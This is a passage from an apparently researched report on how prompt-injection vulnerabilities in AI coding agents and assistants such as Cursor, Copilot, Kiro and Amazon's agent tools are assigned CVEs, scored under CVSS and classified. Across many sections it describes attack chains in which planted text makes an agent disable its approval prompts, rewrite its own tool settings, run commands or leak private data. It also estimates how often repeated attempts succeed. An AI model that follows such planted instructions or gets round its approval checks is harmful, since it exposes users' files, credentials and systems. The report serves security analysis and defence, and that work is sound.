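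Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the vulnerability, so the researchers tested the new version. They found that any change to an MCP entry, even adding a single space, now brought up the approval prompt again. The CVE record came out three days after the release and gave customers a reason to install it that was missing from the notes.

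MCPoison would have fit in the CVE catalogue of twenty years ago, because it is a familiar kind of bug in which a program checks something once and then trusts a changed version of it. CurXecute looks newer because a message in a chat channel triggers it, but Cursor's developers could fix both by changing when the editor asks for approval.

### The vulnerability without a number

According to Cursor's advisory for CurXecute, the attack works "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability" (quoted in SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*). The advisory refers to two vulnerabilities, but only the missing approval check has a CVE identifier. Microsoft's description of the Copilot flaw doesn't mention planted text.

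Recording these flaws this way makes sense because Cursor can release new approval rules under a version number. It can't do the same for a model's tendency to follow instructions in its input, and the model was often trained by another company.

The tendency remained after the August patches. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin described his tests of Copilot in Visual Studio Code that month. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his injections best, but he could still reliably trick it. He also found that the editor kept the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of tools in separate labelled fields, but the server merged them into one text for the model. In July 2026, *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) still called prompt injection an unsolved class of problem, though newer models may resist it better than those of 2025.

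A patched editor can therefore need another patch for what looks like the same attack. In October 2025, Cursor received CVE-2025-59944 for a new way to reach the MCP file. The record, MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), explains that the check protecting the file was case-sensitive. Many computers ignore case in file names, so on those machines planted text could make the agent overwrite the file by using different capitalization in its name. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

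The separate identifier makes sense because the first record concerns creating a file without approval and the later one concerns a faulty comparison of names, although a customer might think Cursor had failed to fix CurXecute. Both attacks start with an agent that follows planted text, and neither fix was meant to change that. Abu calls this pattern "intrinsic" to AI agents and concludes that companies need safeguards that watch an agent while it runs. His employer sells such safeguards, but the October record supports his expectation that the problem would return after a patch.

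Some permission faults are less likely to receive CVE identifiers. Cursor once let users list commands that the agent could run only with permission. Researchers at Backslash found four ways for a manipulated agent to get around the list, and HiddenLayer demonstrated data theft with a similar bypass. SecurityWeek reported that Cursor addressed the problem in version 1.3, but gave no CVE identifier for it. Such a list resembles an injection classifier because there are usually many ways to write the same command. A CNA could reasonably treat it as an inherently imperfect technique under rule 4.1.6, though there is a strong case for giving a bypass that leads to code execution its own identifier.

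Programmers would find it tedious if an agent asked for approval before every action, and they might stop reading the prompts. This helps explain why vendors left so many actions unguarded. Visual Studio Code let agents run tools it considered safe without asking. Stepankin showed that one of these tools was unsafe. It was meant for previewing local websites, but it would also load an outside one and could send it the user's access token as part of the address. According to The Stack, the editor has since required confirmation before an agent reads or writes files outside the workspace. Stepankin hopes that better models will eventually allow fewer confirmations.

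### Amazon's tools: settings the model could change

Several records from the summer of 2026 for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools show the same pattern. A developer who builds an agent with them decides which tools it gets, and the model then calls those tools and fills in their settings. Some of the tools let the model fill in settings that only the human operator should have controlled.

Amazon published five records for faults of this kind within six weeks:

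- On 15 July, AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026) described a memory tool that let the model choose which server to connect to, which could expose the operator's credentials.
- On 31 July, AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) described a web-request tool. Operators could restrict a credential to approved sites, but the model could set the proxy, an intermediary through which the request travels.
- On 3 August, AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) described a tool for running system commands. It asked the operator for approval unless a particular setting was on, and the model could turn that setting on.
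- On 6 August, AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) described three memory tools that kept different customers' data apart only by a label, which was a field exposed to the model.
- On 25 August, Amazon published CVE-2026-78379, the consent bypass in the tool that runs Python code.

The last of these closely resembles a flaw the vendor had just fixed. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), the crafted prompt reached the Python tool through a second tool, which runs several others in one call and would pass along the setting for non-interactive mode. The bypass worked only if a developer had given both tools to the same agent.

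In version 0.8.5, the Python tool takes the approval setting only from an environment variable, which the operator sets before the agent starts. The model can still read planted text and try to turn off approval, but the tool ignores the attempt. This fix is stronger than training the model to refuse, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds. For users who couldn't update immediately, AWS recommended removing one of the two tools, keeping the Python tool away from agents that read untrusted content, and running the agent in an isolated environment with few privileges.

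Amazon openly acknowledges the role of injection, as Cursor's records did in 2025. The title of the 3 August bulletin includes "prompt injection", and the description of CVE-2026-78379 attributes the flaw to improper handling of "input used for LLM prompting". The fixes still work by changing who controls a setting.

Other records from 2026 come closer to treating the injection itself as the flaw. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists CVE-2026-96893, from October, which concerns how GitLab's software assembled the conversation it sent to an agent. A logged-in user could insert text into the agent's instructions and might cause it to run commands that appeared to come from someone else. A GitLab employee found the flaw, and the company fixed it in three supported release lines.

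The other example, CVE-2026-75130, concerns Context7, a service that supplies programming documentation to coding agents over MCP. Its customers could write custom instructions for agents, and Context7 passed these on without sanitizing them. An attacker could use this feature to make a connected agent steal credentials or delete files when the agent requested ordinary documentation. The CNA, VulnCheck, attributed the flaw to Context7, although the agent would carry out the harmful actions.

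These two records show that a CNA will sometimes assign an identifier to an injection route if it can locate the route in a particular product. They still follow the 2025 pattern in their treatment of the model. An agent connected to a repaired Context7 could still obey instructions from another source, and that weakness has no CVE identifier.

### Amazon Kiro: similar faults, different treatment

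Amazon's code editor, Kiro, has had several flaws much like those in Copilot and Cursor, but it is hard to predict which will get a CVE. In 2025, Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* that planted text could make Kiro add an entry to its own MCP settings, and the attacker's code ran as soon as Kiro saved the file. Amazon released a fix on 1 August 2025. AWS's October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), gives the version number, 0.1.42, but no CVE identifier.

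That fix made Kiro ask for confirmation only in Supervised mode. Kiro also has an Autopilot mode, the default for folders the user trusts, in which the agent works with less supervision. In early 2026, Fishbein and Eran Segal of Kodem Security found that Kiro, with its default settings, would still write to its MCP file without approval after reading a malicious web page. Kiro sometimes warned that the file had changed and asked for approval, but it loaded the new settings whatever the user answered. The attack succeeded within one or two attempts.

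The researchers reported this on 11 February. On 3 April, AWS told them that the latest release contained a fix but did not name the version, so they tested 0.11.130 and confirmed that the attack no longer worked. When Fishbein published her account on 20 July, she wrote that Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE.

Yet Amazon had already published a very similar one on 2 June. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) described missing restrictions on Kiro's file-writing tool. Planted instructions could use the tool to change files that run commands automatically. Amazon had fixed the flaw in version 0.11 and credited another security company, Cymulate. GCVE's record, *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (2026), classes the flaw as a permission error.

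Fishbein's flaw may well be the one recorded as CVE-2026-10591. Both flaws involve the file-writing tool, both were gone in version 0.11, and one press account lists the MCP file among those the CVE covers. If a single repair fixed both, they would generally share one identifier under the CVE rules, and Amazon was right not to issue a second. Amazon could still have told Fishbein which number applied. Readers could not tell from her account that a record might already exist.

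A year after the Copilot record, Cymulate researchers were still finding this type of fault. In *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) report related problems in Cursor's command-line tool, OpenAI's Codex desktop app and Google's Gemini command-line tool, as well as Kiro.

Another Kiro flaw, which became public in August 2026, leaks data rather than running code. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes an attack that begins when the victim opens a malicious project through its workspace file and sends the agent any message. Content in the project then makes the agent read private information on the computer and write it into the editor's configuration. Powers, a Kiro feature that loads bundles of tools and instructions, uses that configuration to contact an outside server and sends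 the private information with the request.

The flaw again lies in what the agent is allowed to write and what the editor does with the result. Mindgard, the security company that found it, attributes the flaw to the whole sequence rather than any single step. According to Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*, the company reported the flaw on 11 December 2025. Amazon fixed it five weeks later, in Kiro version 0.8.140 on 15 January 2026, but it has no CVE identifier.

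Mindgard's attack worked even in folders the user hadn't trusted, so Microsoft's reason for refusing an identifier for the file-name attack on Copilot Chat, that the user had chosen to trust the folder, doesn't fit this case well. Amazon's policy requires a severity score of at least 4.0 and one of several other grounds, which can be that the flaw requires customers to act. An Amazon spokesperson told The Hacker News that customers should install the latest version to receive such fixes, so this flaw seems to meet the policy unless Amazon scored it below 4.0.

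Because the flaw had no CVE record, an administrator who relied on CVE alerts would have received no alert about it in January, when a fix was available for Kiro 0.7. On 2 June, CVE-2026-10591 marked every version before 0.11 as vulnerable, and updating in response would also have installed the January fix. In the four and a half months between, a company could have been running an editor with a known data leak that its scanner did not report.

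## Scoring an exploit that works only some of the time

Amazon's threshold of 4.0 is a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, an American nonprofit that supports incident response teams. Microsoft and GitHub used version 3.1 for the Copilot, Cursor and EchoLeak records. In that version, a person rates eight properties of a flaw, and a formula converts the ratings into a score. An injection attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, but its success rate is not one of the eight properties.

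### The ratings and the formula

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives almost every rating a numerical weight:

| Metric | What the scorer rates | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
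| Privileges Required (PR) | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for the last two if scope changes) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

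The calculation has four steps:

1. Combined harm = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A).
2. Impact = 6.42 × combined harm if scope is unchanged. If scope changes, impact = 7.52 × (combined harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined harm − 0.02)¹⁵.
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
4. Score = impact + exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

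Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and anything from 9.0 is critical.

To set the weights, FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands by judgement, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those bands. The group accepted results up to 0.5 outside the intended band. The weights are therefore not probabilities, so the 0.44 for high complexity doesn't mean that such attacks work 44% of the time.

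### Copilot: how one rating moves the score

Microsoft rated CVE-2025-53773 as a local attack of low complexity. In its view the attacker needs no privileges but does need a user to take part, and scope stays unchanged. MITRE's copy of the record stores these ratings as a coded list, called a vector, which begins AV:L/AC:L. An attacker who can run any command can read, change or delete the victim's files, so all three kinds of harm are high:

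- Combined harm = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835
- Score = 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8

Someone else could reasonably have rated the same flaw differently. Changing one rating at a time gives these results:

| Change to Microsoft's vector | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 7.8 |
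| Attack Complexity from Low to High | 1.05 | 7.0 |
| Attack Vector from Local to Network | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| User Interaction from Required to None | 2.52 | 8.4 |
| Scope from Unchanged to Changed | 1.83 | 8.6 |

These four ratings are the most open to dispute for injection flaws. Depending on how they are set, the Copilot flaw can score anywhere from 7.0 to 10.0. It can't drop below high severity, because the impact alone contributes almost six points.

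### Cursor: three numbers for one flaw

CurXecute, the flaw that let planted text create Cursor's tool settings file, has three scores. GitHub, which assigned the CVE identifier, rated it as a network attack of high complexity that needs low privileges and no user interaction, with changed scope and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. MITRE's copy of the record lists a score of 8.6 beside these ratings, but the CVSS formula gives 8.5. The sum of impact (6.048) and exploitability (1.777), multiplied by 1.08, is 8.451, which is rounded up. The NVD also lists GitHub's ratings with a score of 8.5, according to a combined copy of its entry and the MITRE record.

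The extra tenth of a point, which is well within FIRST's tolerance, probably comes from GitHub's software. In *Miscalculation of CVSS 3.1 score vs. NVD/FIRST CVSS calculator*, GitHub user srmish-jfrog reported the same kind of mismatch for another flaw, which GitHub scored at 9.7 and the official calculators at 9.6. CVSS has a second formula that customers can use to adjust a score to their own systems. When scope changes, the last term of the second formula's impact calculation differs slightly from the base formula's, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The second formula gives 8.6 for Cursor and 9.7 for the other flaw, so GitHub apparently used it by mistake.

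The third score, 9.8, reflects a real disagreement between the NVD and GitHub. NVD analysts gave the flaw their own vector, which differs from GitHub's in rating the complexity lower, requiring no privileges and marking scope as "unchanged". *PT-2025-31649* (2025), an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, lists the NVD's vector and score. Neither GitHub nor the NVD gives reasons in its entry, but FIRST's definitions help in judging between them.

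The NVD has the better case on privileges. FIRST counts only access to the vulnerable system and advises that attacks relying on tricking a user usually need none. In Aim Labs' demonstration, the attacker had to post in a Slack channel but needed no access to the victim's copy of Cursor.

FIRST tells scorers to assume that the product is already in whatever configuration the attack needs. The attack in the record works only if the settings file doesn't exist yet, and GitHub may have chosen high complexity for that reason, but FIRST's rule means this condition wouldn't justify the rating. High complexity would have to rest on something else, such as the planted text sometimes having no effect on the model.

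GitHub and the NVD both rated user interaction as "none", although the programmer in the demonstration had to ask Cursor to summarise messages. Microsoft rated a very similar flaw in Copilot as local, with user interaction required. Microsoft's vector for Copilot differs from the NVD's for Cursor only in those two ratings, which account for the whole gap between Microsoft's score of 7.8 and the NVD's 9.8. According to a combined copy of the NVD entry and the MITRE record, the NVD analysed the Copilot flaw but did not score it, so there is no second score to compare with Microsoft's.

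### EchoLeak: critical or high?

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 and the NVD scored it at 7.5. Both vectors are in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). They agree on everything except scope and integrity:

| Ratings | Score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: scope changed, low integrity harm | 9.3 |
| Microsoft's vector with no integrity harm | 8.6 |
| Microsoft's vector with scope unchanged | 8.2 |
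| NVD: scope unchanged, no integrity harm | 7.5 |

This time the NVD published its reasons, in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025), which compares its ratings with Microsoft's on 40 records. The NVD's analysts found it unclear whether scope changed, with "no identification of security boundaries being crossed", and identified no harm to integrity.

Those reasons probably reflect the contents of the record more than the flaw itself. NVD staff work from public material, and Microsoft's description was one sentence that mentioned only information disclosure. The comparison dates from 18 July 2025, more than two weeks before the CVE Program added a link to Aim's account. An analyst could have found that account elsewhere, but the reasons match what someone would write after reading only Microsoft's sentence.

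The NVD also seems to rate scope as unchanged by default. Microsoft rated scope as changed in 13 of the 40 records, and the NVD accepted only one of those ratings, rejecting the other 12 with the same wording. Across all eight metrics, the two agreed on 263 of 320 ratings, or 82%.

Other databases don't consistently follow one scorer. Positive Technologies used the NVD's 9.8 for Cursor, but its *PT-2025-25212* (2025) uses Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak. In both cases, the company lists the higher score.

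### Is an unreliable attack a complex one?

When an attack works only some of the time, it may be unclear whether its Attack Complexity is low or high. Low complexity, as FIRST defines it, means partly that an attacker "can expect repeatable success when attacking the vulnerable component." Complexity is high if "a successful attack depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control", so that the attacker must put in some measurable effort before expecting success.

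FIRST's examples of high complexity include an exploit that an attacker has to repeat to win a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order. An injection that sometimes fails because the model's output is partly random is similar. In a footnote, FIRST adds that the amount of extra effort doesn't matter, only that some is necessary. On a literal reading, an attack that typically needs several tries has high complexity, even if each try takes almost no effort.

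However, FIRST also tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the target's weaknesses and default defences in advance. Scorers should therefore consider the success rate of the best known version of the attack, not the researcher's first draft. Radware's early ShadowLeak emails failed, but the final one worked in every test, so ShadowLeak would have low attack complexity. Rehberger's invisible instructions to Copilot were unreliable, but his visible ones gave an attacker a better option, so Microsoft's rating of low attack complexity for that flaw is reasonable.

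The remaining attacks are those that often fail even in their best version. A 95% success rate surely counts as repeatable success, and a 10% rate hardly does, but FIRST sets no cut-off between them.

NVD analysts have taken a stricter view of what counts as high complexity. GitLab chose "high" for CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection flaw in its own software. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitLab Inc* (2025) shows that an analyst changed this to "low" after finding no race condition, no secret specific to the installation, and no need to intercept traffic. The NVD gave the same explanation for at least ten other GitLab records, so the reasoning was not specific to language models. That change alone would have raised GitLab's score from 6.4 to 7.3, but the NVD also rated the impact on integrity as none, so its vector scores 5.7.

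FIRST's definition supports rating complexity as "high" for an attack that usually fails, and the NVD applies that definition through a narrower, three-item checklist. But either way, the rating gives little indication of how often an attack works. A high rating lowers the exploitability score by 43%, whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

CVSS 3.1 takes some account of reliability in its optional temporal metrics, which cover conditions that change over time. One of these metrics rates the available exploit code. Code is "functional" if it works in most situations where the flaw exists, and "proof-of-concept" if it doesn't work in all situations and may need substantial changes by a skilled attacker. The lowest value, "unproven", means no exploit code exists or the attack is theoretical.

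Microsoft rated both the Copilot flaw and EchoLeak as unproven, and kept those ratings when it updated the records in February 2026. The Copilot rating is hard to defend, because Rehberger had published a working demonstration and the NVD labels the link to it "Exploit". With an official fix available, "unproven" gives the Copilot flaw a temporal score of 6.8, and "proof-of-concept" would give 7.0. Few readers will notice either number, since the databases show the base score of 7.8.

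### Why a low success rate may not protect anyone

Suppose an injection works on 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the attacker has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
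| 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row shows roughly the success rate that Adversa AI reported for its attack on Grok, so an attacker who can try five times will probably succeed.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may not hold. If an attack fails because one model version always refuses it, sending the same text to the same person again achieves nothing. The attacker could reword the text or send it to other people. Suppose 10% of a large company's employees use a setup on which the attack always works, and the rest use one on which it never does. Sending 20 messages to one random employee then has a 10% chance of succeeding, but sending one message to each of 20 random employees again has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

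If 1,000 programmers ask their assistants about a poisoned repository, and each faces a 10% chance of a successful attack, the attacker can expect about 100 victims from a single planted file. This expected number is the same whether or not the attacks succeed independently of each other.

In practice, an attacker is limited by how many times they can try without being noticed. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and if the injection fails, the victim may see only an ordinary summary and suspect nothing. But the attacker can't make an employee ask Copilot a question, so 20 emails don't guarantee 20 attempts. An assistant might also point out the planted instructions to the user, so a single failure could expose the whole campaign. An attack that works 1% of the time is a modest risk if it depends on one careful administrator, but a more serious one in a popular repository.

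### Does asking an assistant a question count as user interaction?

Microsoft rated EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, although an employee had to ask Copilot a question. FIRST defines interaction as required whenever a user has to "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited", even if that action is neither careless nor unusual.

The literal reading therefore favours "required" for user interaction, which would lower Microsoft's 9.3 to 8.2 and the NVD's 7.5 to 6.5. The practical argument against this is that companies buy an assistant so that employees can ask it questions, so the action the attacker is waiting for will almost certainly happen. On this view, treating it like a click on a suspicious link understates the victim's exposure.

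Microsoft may have reasoned this way, but it rated user interaction as required for the Copilot coding flaw, where the programmer also asks an ordinary question. One possible difference is that the programmer has often chosen to open the attacker's project, while an office worker doesn't choose to receive the attacker's email, but FIRST's wording doesn't include this distinction.

### Does planted text arrive locally or over the network?

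Microsoft's title for the Copilot flaw includes "remote code execution", but Microsoft rates its Attack Vector as local. Both can be correct because "remote" refers to the attacker's location, while Attack Vector describes how the attack reaches the vulnerable software.

Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* describes a change in version 3 that makes a malicious PDF a local attack rather than a network one, even if the attacker is on another continent, because the attacker has to trick someone into opening a file. A README with planted instructions fits this rule well.

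Microsoft's "local" rating of the Copilot flaw describes the simplest version of the attack, in which the text is already in the project folder. The rating fits less well when the text is planted in a GitHub issue, a web page, or a Slack message that arrives through an MCP server, because a coding agent may fetch it from the internet itself. Rehberger listed web pages and GitHub issues among the places where an attacker could put instructions for Copilot. FIRST describes the base score as assuming a reasonable worst case, which supports a "network" rating when at least one practical route runs over a network. The Copilot flaw would then score 8.8.

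The attack vector is fairly clear for a hosted assistant, because the vulnerable software runs on the vendor's servers and receives the attacker's text over the internet.

### Does scope change?

Scope changes when a flaw in one component affects something that a different security authority controls. A security authority is whatever enforces access rules, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. In FIRST's example, a database that serves only one application counts as part of that application's scope, even if it has its own access controls.

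Microsoft 365 Copilot reads mailboxes and files that people also use without it, so those mailboxes and files aren't part of Copilot in the way that FIRST's database is part of its application. This supports Microsoft's view that scope changed. In the NVD's favour, Copilot reads only what the employee may already read, and Microsoft 365 enforces those permissions throughout.

For coding tools, scope depends on whether an approval prompt is a security boundary. Scope normally stays unchanged when a PDF reader runs hidden code with the user's own permissions, and Microsoft and the NVD treated Copilot and Cursor the same way. But Cursor's approval rules are meant to keep the agent from doing everything the user can do, much as a sandbox would. If those rules count as a security authority, scope changes when the agent escapes them and runs commands on the operating system, as GitHub decided.

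### A 2024 test of the scoring systems

Before any of these records existed, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested how well existing scoring systems could rank attacks on language models in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They scored 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, under four systems, including CVSS and SSVC. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI proposed the ratings, and the researchers averaged them and checked the reasoning. The eight prompt injection attacks received CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3.

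They concluded that scores varied little between attacks, and that scoring systems with fixed sets of values, such as CVSS, suit these attacks poorly. They called for more flexible systems designed for language models.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. A spread from 5.9 to 9.3 runs from medium to critical, so CVSS did separate at least some of the injections. Averaging three sets of ratings also pulls the results towards the middle. In a test on nine older CVEs, the AI ratings matched the existing CVSS vector for seven, but all nine were public, so the existing ratings may have been in the models' training data. The AI ratings also differed from the existing ones on at least one SSVC answer for eight of the nine.

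Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept that CVSS distinguishes poorly between isolated attacks, but argue that it works better on complete attack paths. They modelled attacks on a healthcare assistant as trees of steps. To leak patient records, for example, an attacker must first control what reaches the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then inject instructions. The researchers scored the exploitability of each step, combined these scores into one for the path, and took the impact from the attacker's final goal. They had to assume ratings for steps that had no CVE, and they applied the method to only one modelled system. Still, the published records for Copilot and Cursor already take a somewhat similar approach. They score the route from planted text to a running command, and a model obeying the text would not have a comparable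 impact on its own.

### CVSS 4.0 and systems designed for AI

CVSS 4.0 deals with several of these disputes by splitting the metrics. Attack Complexity now covers only what the attacker must do to get past built-in defences, according to CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*. EchoLeak would probably rate as high because Aim had to evade a classifier and a link filter. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, which reproduces the wording, includes among these the possible need to launch an attack several times against one target before it succeeds. An injection that fails at random fits that description almost exactly.

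User interaction also has a middle value, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists as "passive", between "none" and "active". Passive broadly means that the victim only uses the product normally, as the employee did when asking Copilot a question. Version 4.0 also drops the scope metric, and scorers rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems.

The Attack Requirements metric in CVSS 4.0 has only two values, so an attack that works 60% of the time gets the same rating as one that works 1% of the time. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* explains that the 4.0 base score assumes the most severe threat until someone adds information about real attacks. A 4.0 vector would have made the scorers' reasoning clearer, but none of the records for Copilot, Cursor and EchoLeak includes one.

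OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, runs a project called AIVSS that scores flaws in AI agents. It starts from a CVSS score and raises it for traits such as autonomy, access to tools and unpredictable behaviour. Unpredictability therefore raises the score, while high attack complexity in CVSS 3.1 lowers it. Both adjustments can make sense, because an unpredictable agent is harder to defend and also harder to attack reliably. But a vendor that combined them carelessly could count the same randomness twice, in opposite directions.

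Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems avoids the calculation by rating an injection on what the attacker can do to another user and whether that user has to do anything. This focus on security harm suits vendors deciding what to fix first. It also makes the rating depend even more on whether asking an assistant something counts as interaction.

### SSVC and EPSS

SSVC handles unreliable attacks better than any of these scores. It counts a low random chance of total control as only partial impact, but CERT/CC explains "low" as a chance that the attacker can't reasonably overcome by trying enough times. An injection that works 10% of the time would therefore count as total impact if the attacker can easily repeat it.

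CISA gave the Copilot and Cursor records the same three ratings: no known exploitation, not automatable, and total impact. These ratings are more useful to an administrator than the scores of 7.8 and 9.8, which suggest an unjustified difference in urgency. Under CISA's 2026 deadlines, a federal agency with either editor on an office laptop that can't be reached from the internet could wait until the next scheduled upgrade to apply the fix.

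SSVC ratings also involve judgement. CISA rated EchoLeak as automatable, although the attack couldn't proceed until an employee asked a question. CISA first rated the impact as partial (OpenCVE, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2025) but had changed the rating to total by 14 June 2025, three days after publication (GCVE).

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, not how often an attempt succeeds. The estimates change a lot over time. The estimate for the Copilot flaw was 5.8% in a listing by Exploit Intel (2025) and 12.1% on 10 June 2026. The estimate for the Cursor flaw was 1.8% on 19 October 2026, although the NVD scored its severity at 9.8.

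EchoLeak's EPSS estimate was about 0.1% in early July 2025, a month after Microsoft announced the fix. OpenCVE later listed it at 11.3%, and on 16 November 2026 it was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of all scored CVEs. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers a year and a half earlier, leaving customers no vulnerable copy to attack. Someone might still send an email that attempts the exploit, but a team that ranked its patching by EPSS would put a flaw it can't patch near the top.

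## Classifying injection flaws and finding them in the databases

A search of a vulnerability database can find every record that names Cursor or has a score above 9, but not every prompt injection flaw, because CNAs describe these flaws in different words and file them under different types of error. CWE, the catalogue that classifies flaws by the kind of mistake that caused them, has a label for prompt injection, but most of the best-known injection records don't have it.

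### CWE-1427

That label is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it on 21 June 2024, and MITRE added it to the catalogue in version 4.16 on 19 November. GCVE's copy of the entry also credits two earlier proposals, the first from March 2023, about 20 months before prompt injection got its own number.

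The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from telling the data apart from the developer's instructions. In MITRE's first example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. A user types a number followed by an order to write a pirate poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes the poem as well. The programmer can fix this by rejecting any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits.

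This fix works only because a CWE number has a fixed format. An email can contain any text, so the developer of an email assistant has no equivalent check. MITRE still rates sanitizing the input as highly effective against the weakness in general, which seems too optimistic given how easily attackers reword their instructions.

According to a note in the entry, CWE-1427 applies only if the fault lies in how the product generated the prompt. A different label might be needed if the product drew on third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", but the note doesn't include an alternative. The entry's description also contains a warning about such sources, including Wikipedia pages that a product retrieves. A CNA classifying a flaw exploited through a poisoned email could therefore defend using either CWE-1427 or another label.

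MITRE is cautious here because it treats "prompt injection" as the name of an attack that can exploit several kinds of error. MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, an April 2026 list of weaknesses related to AI, acknowledges that attacks on AI are still hard to tell apart from the weaknesses they exploit.

### What each vendor's label implies

| Record | Label | Error the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | CWE-1427 | The prompt didn't keep outside text apart from instructions |
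| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | CWE-77 | The product built a command from outside input without neutralizing special elements |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | CWE-78 and CWE-829 | The same error in an operating system command, and use of functionality from an untrusted source |
| Eclipse Theia | CWE-829 and CWE-1427 | Use of functionality from an untrusted source, and the prompt error |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix, CVE-2026-123653 | CWE-1427 and CWE-349 | The prompt error, and accepting untrusted data along with trusted data |

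GitLab classified its flaw as CWE-1427, which locates the fault in the prompt. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. GCVE's copy of the record shows that GitLab reserved the CVE number in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025. CWE-1427 did not exist in April 2024, so GitLab could not have used it if it had published the record immediately.

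Microsoft's choice of CWE-77, command injection, is broader than CWE-1427 but defensible. The catalogue lists CWE-77 as the parent of CWE-1427, which makes a prompt a kind of command, and MITRE added a prompt injection example to CWE-77 in July 2024. But CWE-1427 was almost nine months old when Microsoft published the Copilot record. CWE-77 also suggests that Microsoft could fix the problem by cleaning up a command, whereas the attack worked because the agent could turn off its own approval prompts.

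Cursor's CWE-78 label describes the end of the attack, when the operating system runs the attacker's command. CWE-829 is closer to the cause, because Cursor started a tool server that an outsider had chosen. Neither label shows that a language model was involved.

The last two records in the table show a way around MITRE's note. In Theia, a development environment, a malicious repository could replace the assistant's instructions with the attacker's. The record describes this as indirect prompt injection, and GCVE lists it under both CWE-829 and CWE-1427. With two labels, a CNA can record the misplaced trust, and people who search for prompt injection can still find the flaw.

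The company that assigns the identifier also affects the label. Microsoft declined to treat Tenable's file-name attack on Copilot Chat as a vulnerability. When Tenable found a similar flaw in the code editor Windsurf, it acted as the CNA and published CVE-2025-36730 in October 2025 with the label CWE-1427. Amazon has used the same label for a Strands Agents Tools record, but its Kiro record, which also involves planted instructions, has a permissions label.

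### The records from before the label

Injection flaws had CVE identifiers well before CWE-1427 existed. One of the earliest is CVE-2023-32786 in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. An attacker could use a prompt to make the service fetch any web address. MITRE now lists it as an example of CWE-1427 leading to CWE-918, the category for tricking a server into sending requests.

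Jordan (2025), in *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, lists four from 2024:

- CVE-2024-5565 in Vanna.AI, which turns questions into database queries. Planted instructions could make it run the attacker's Python code instead of drawing a chart.
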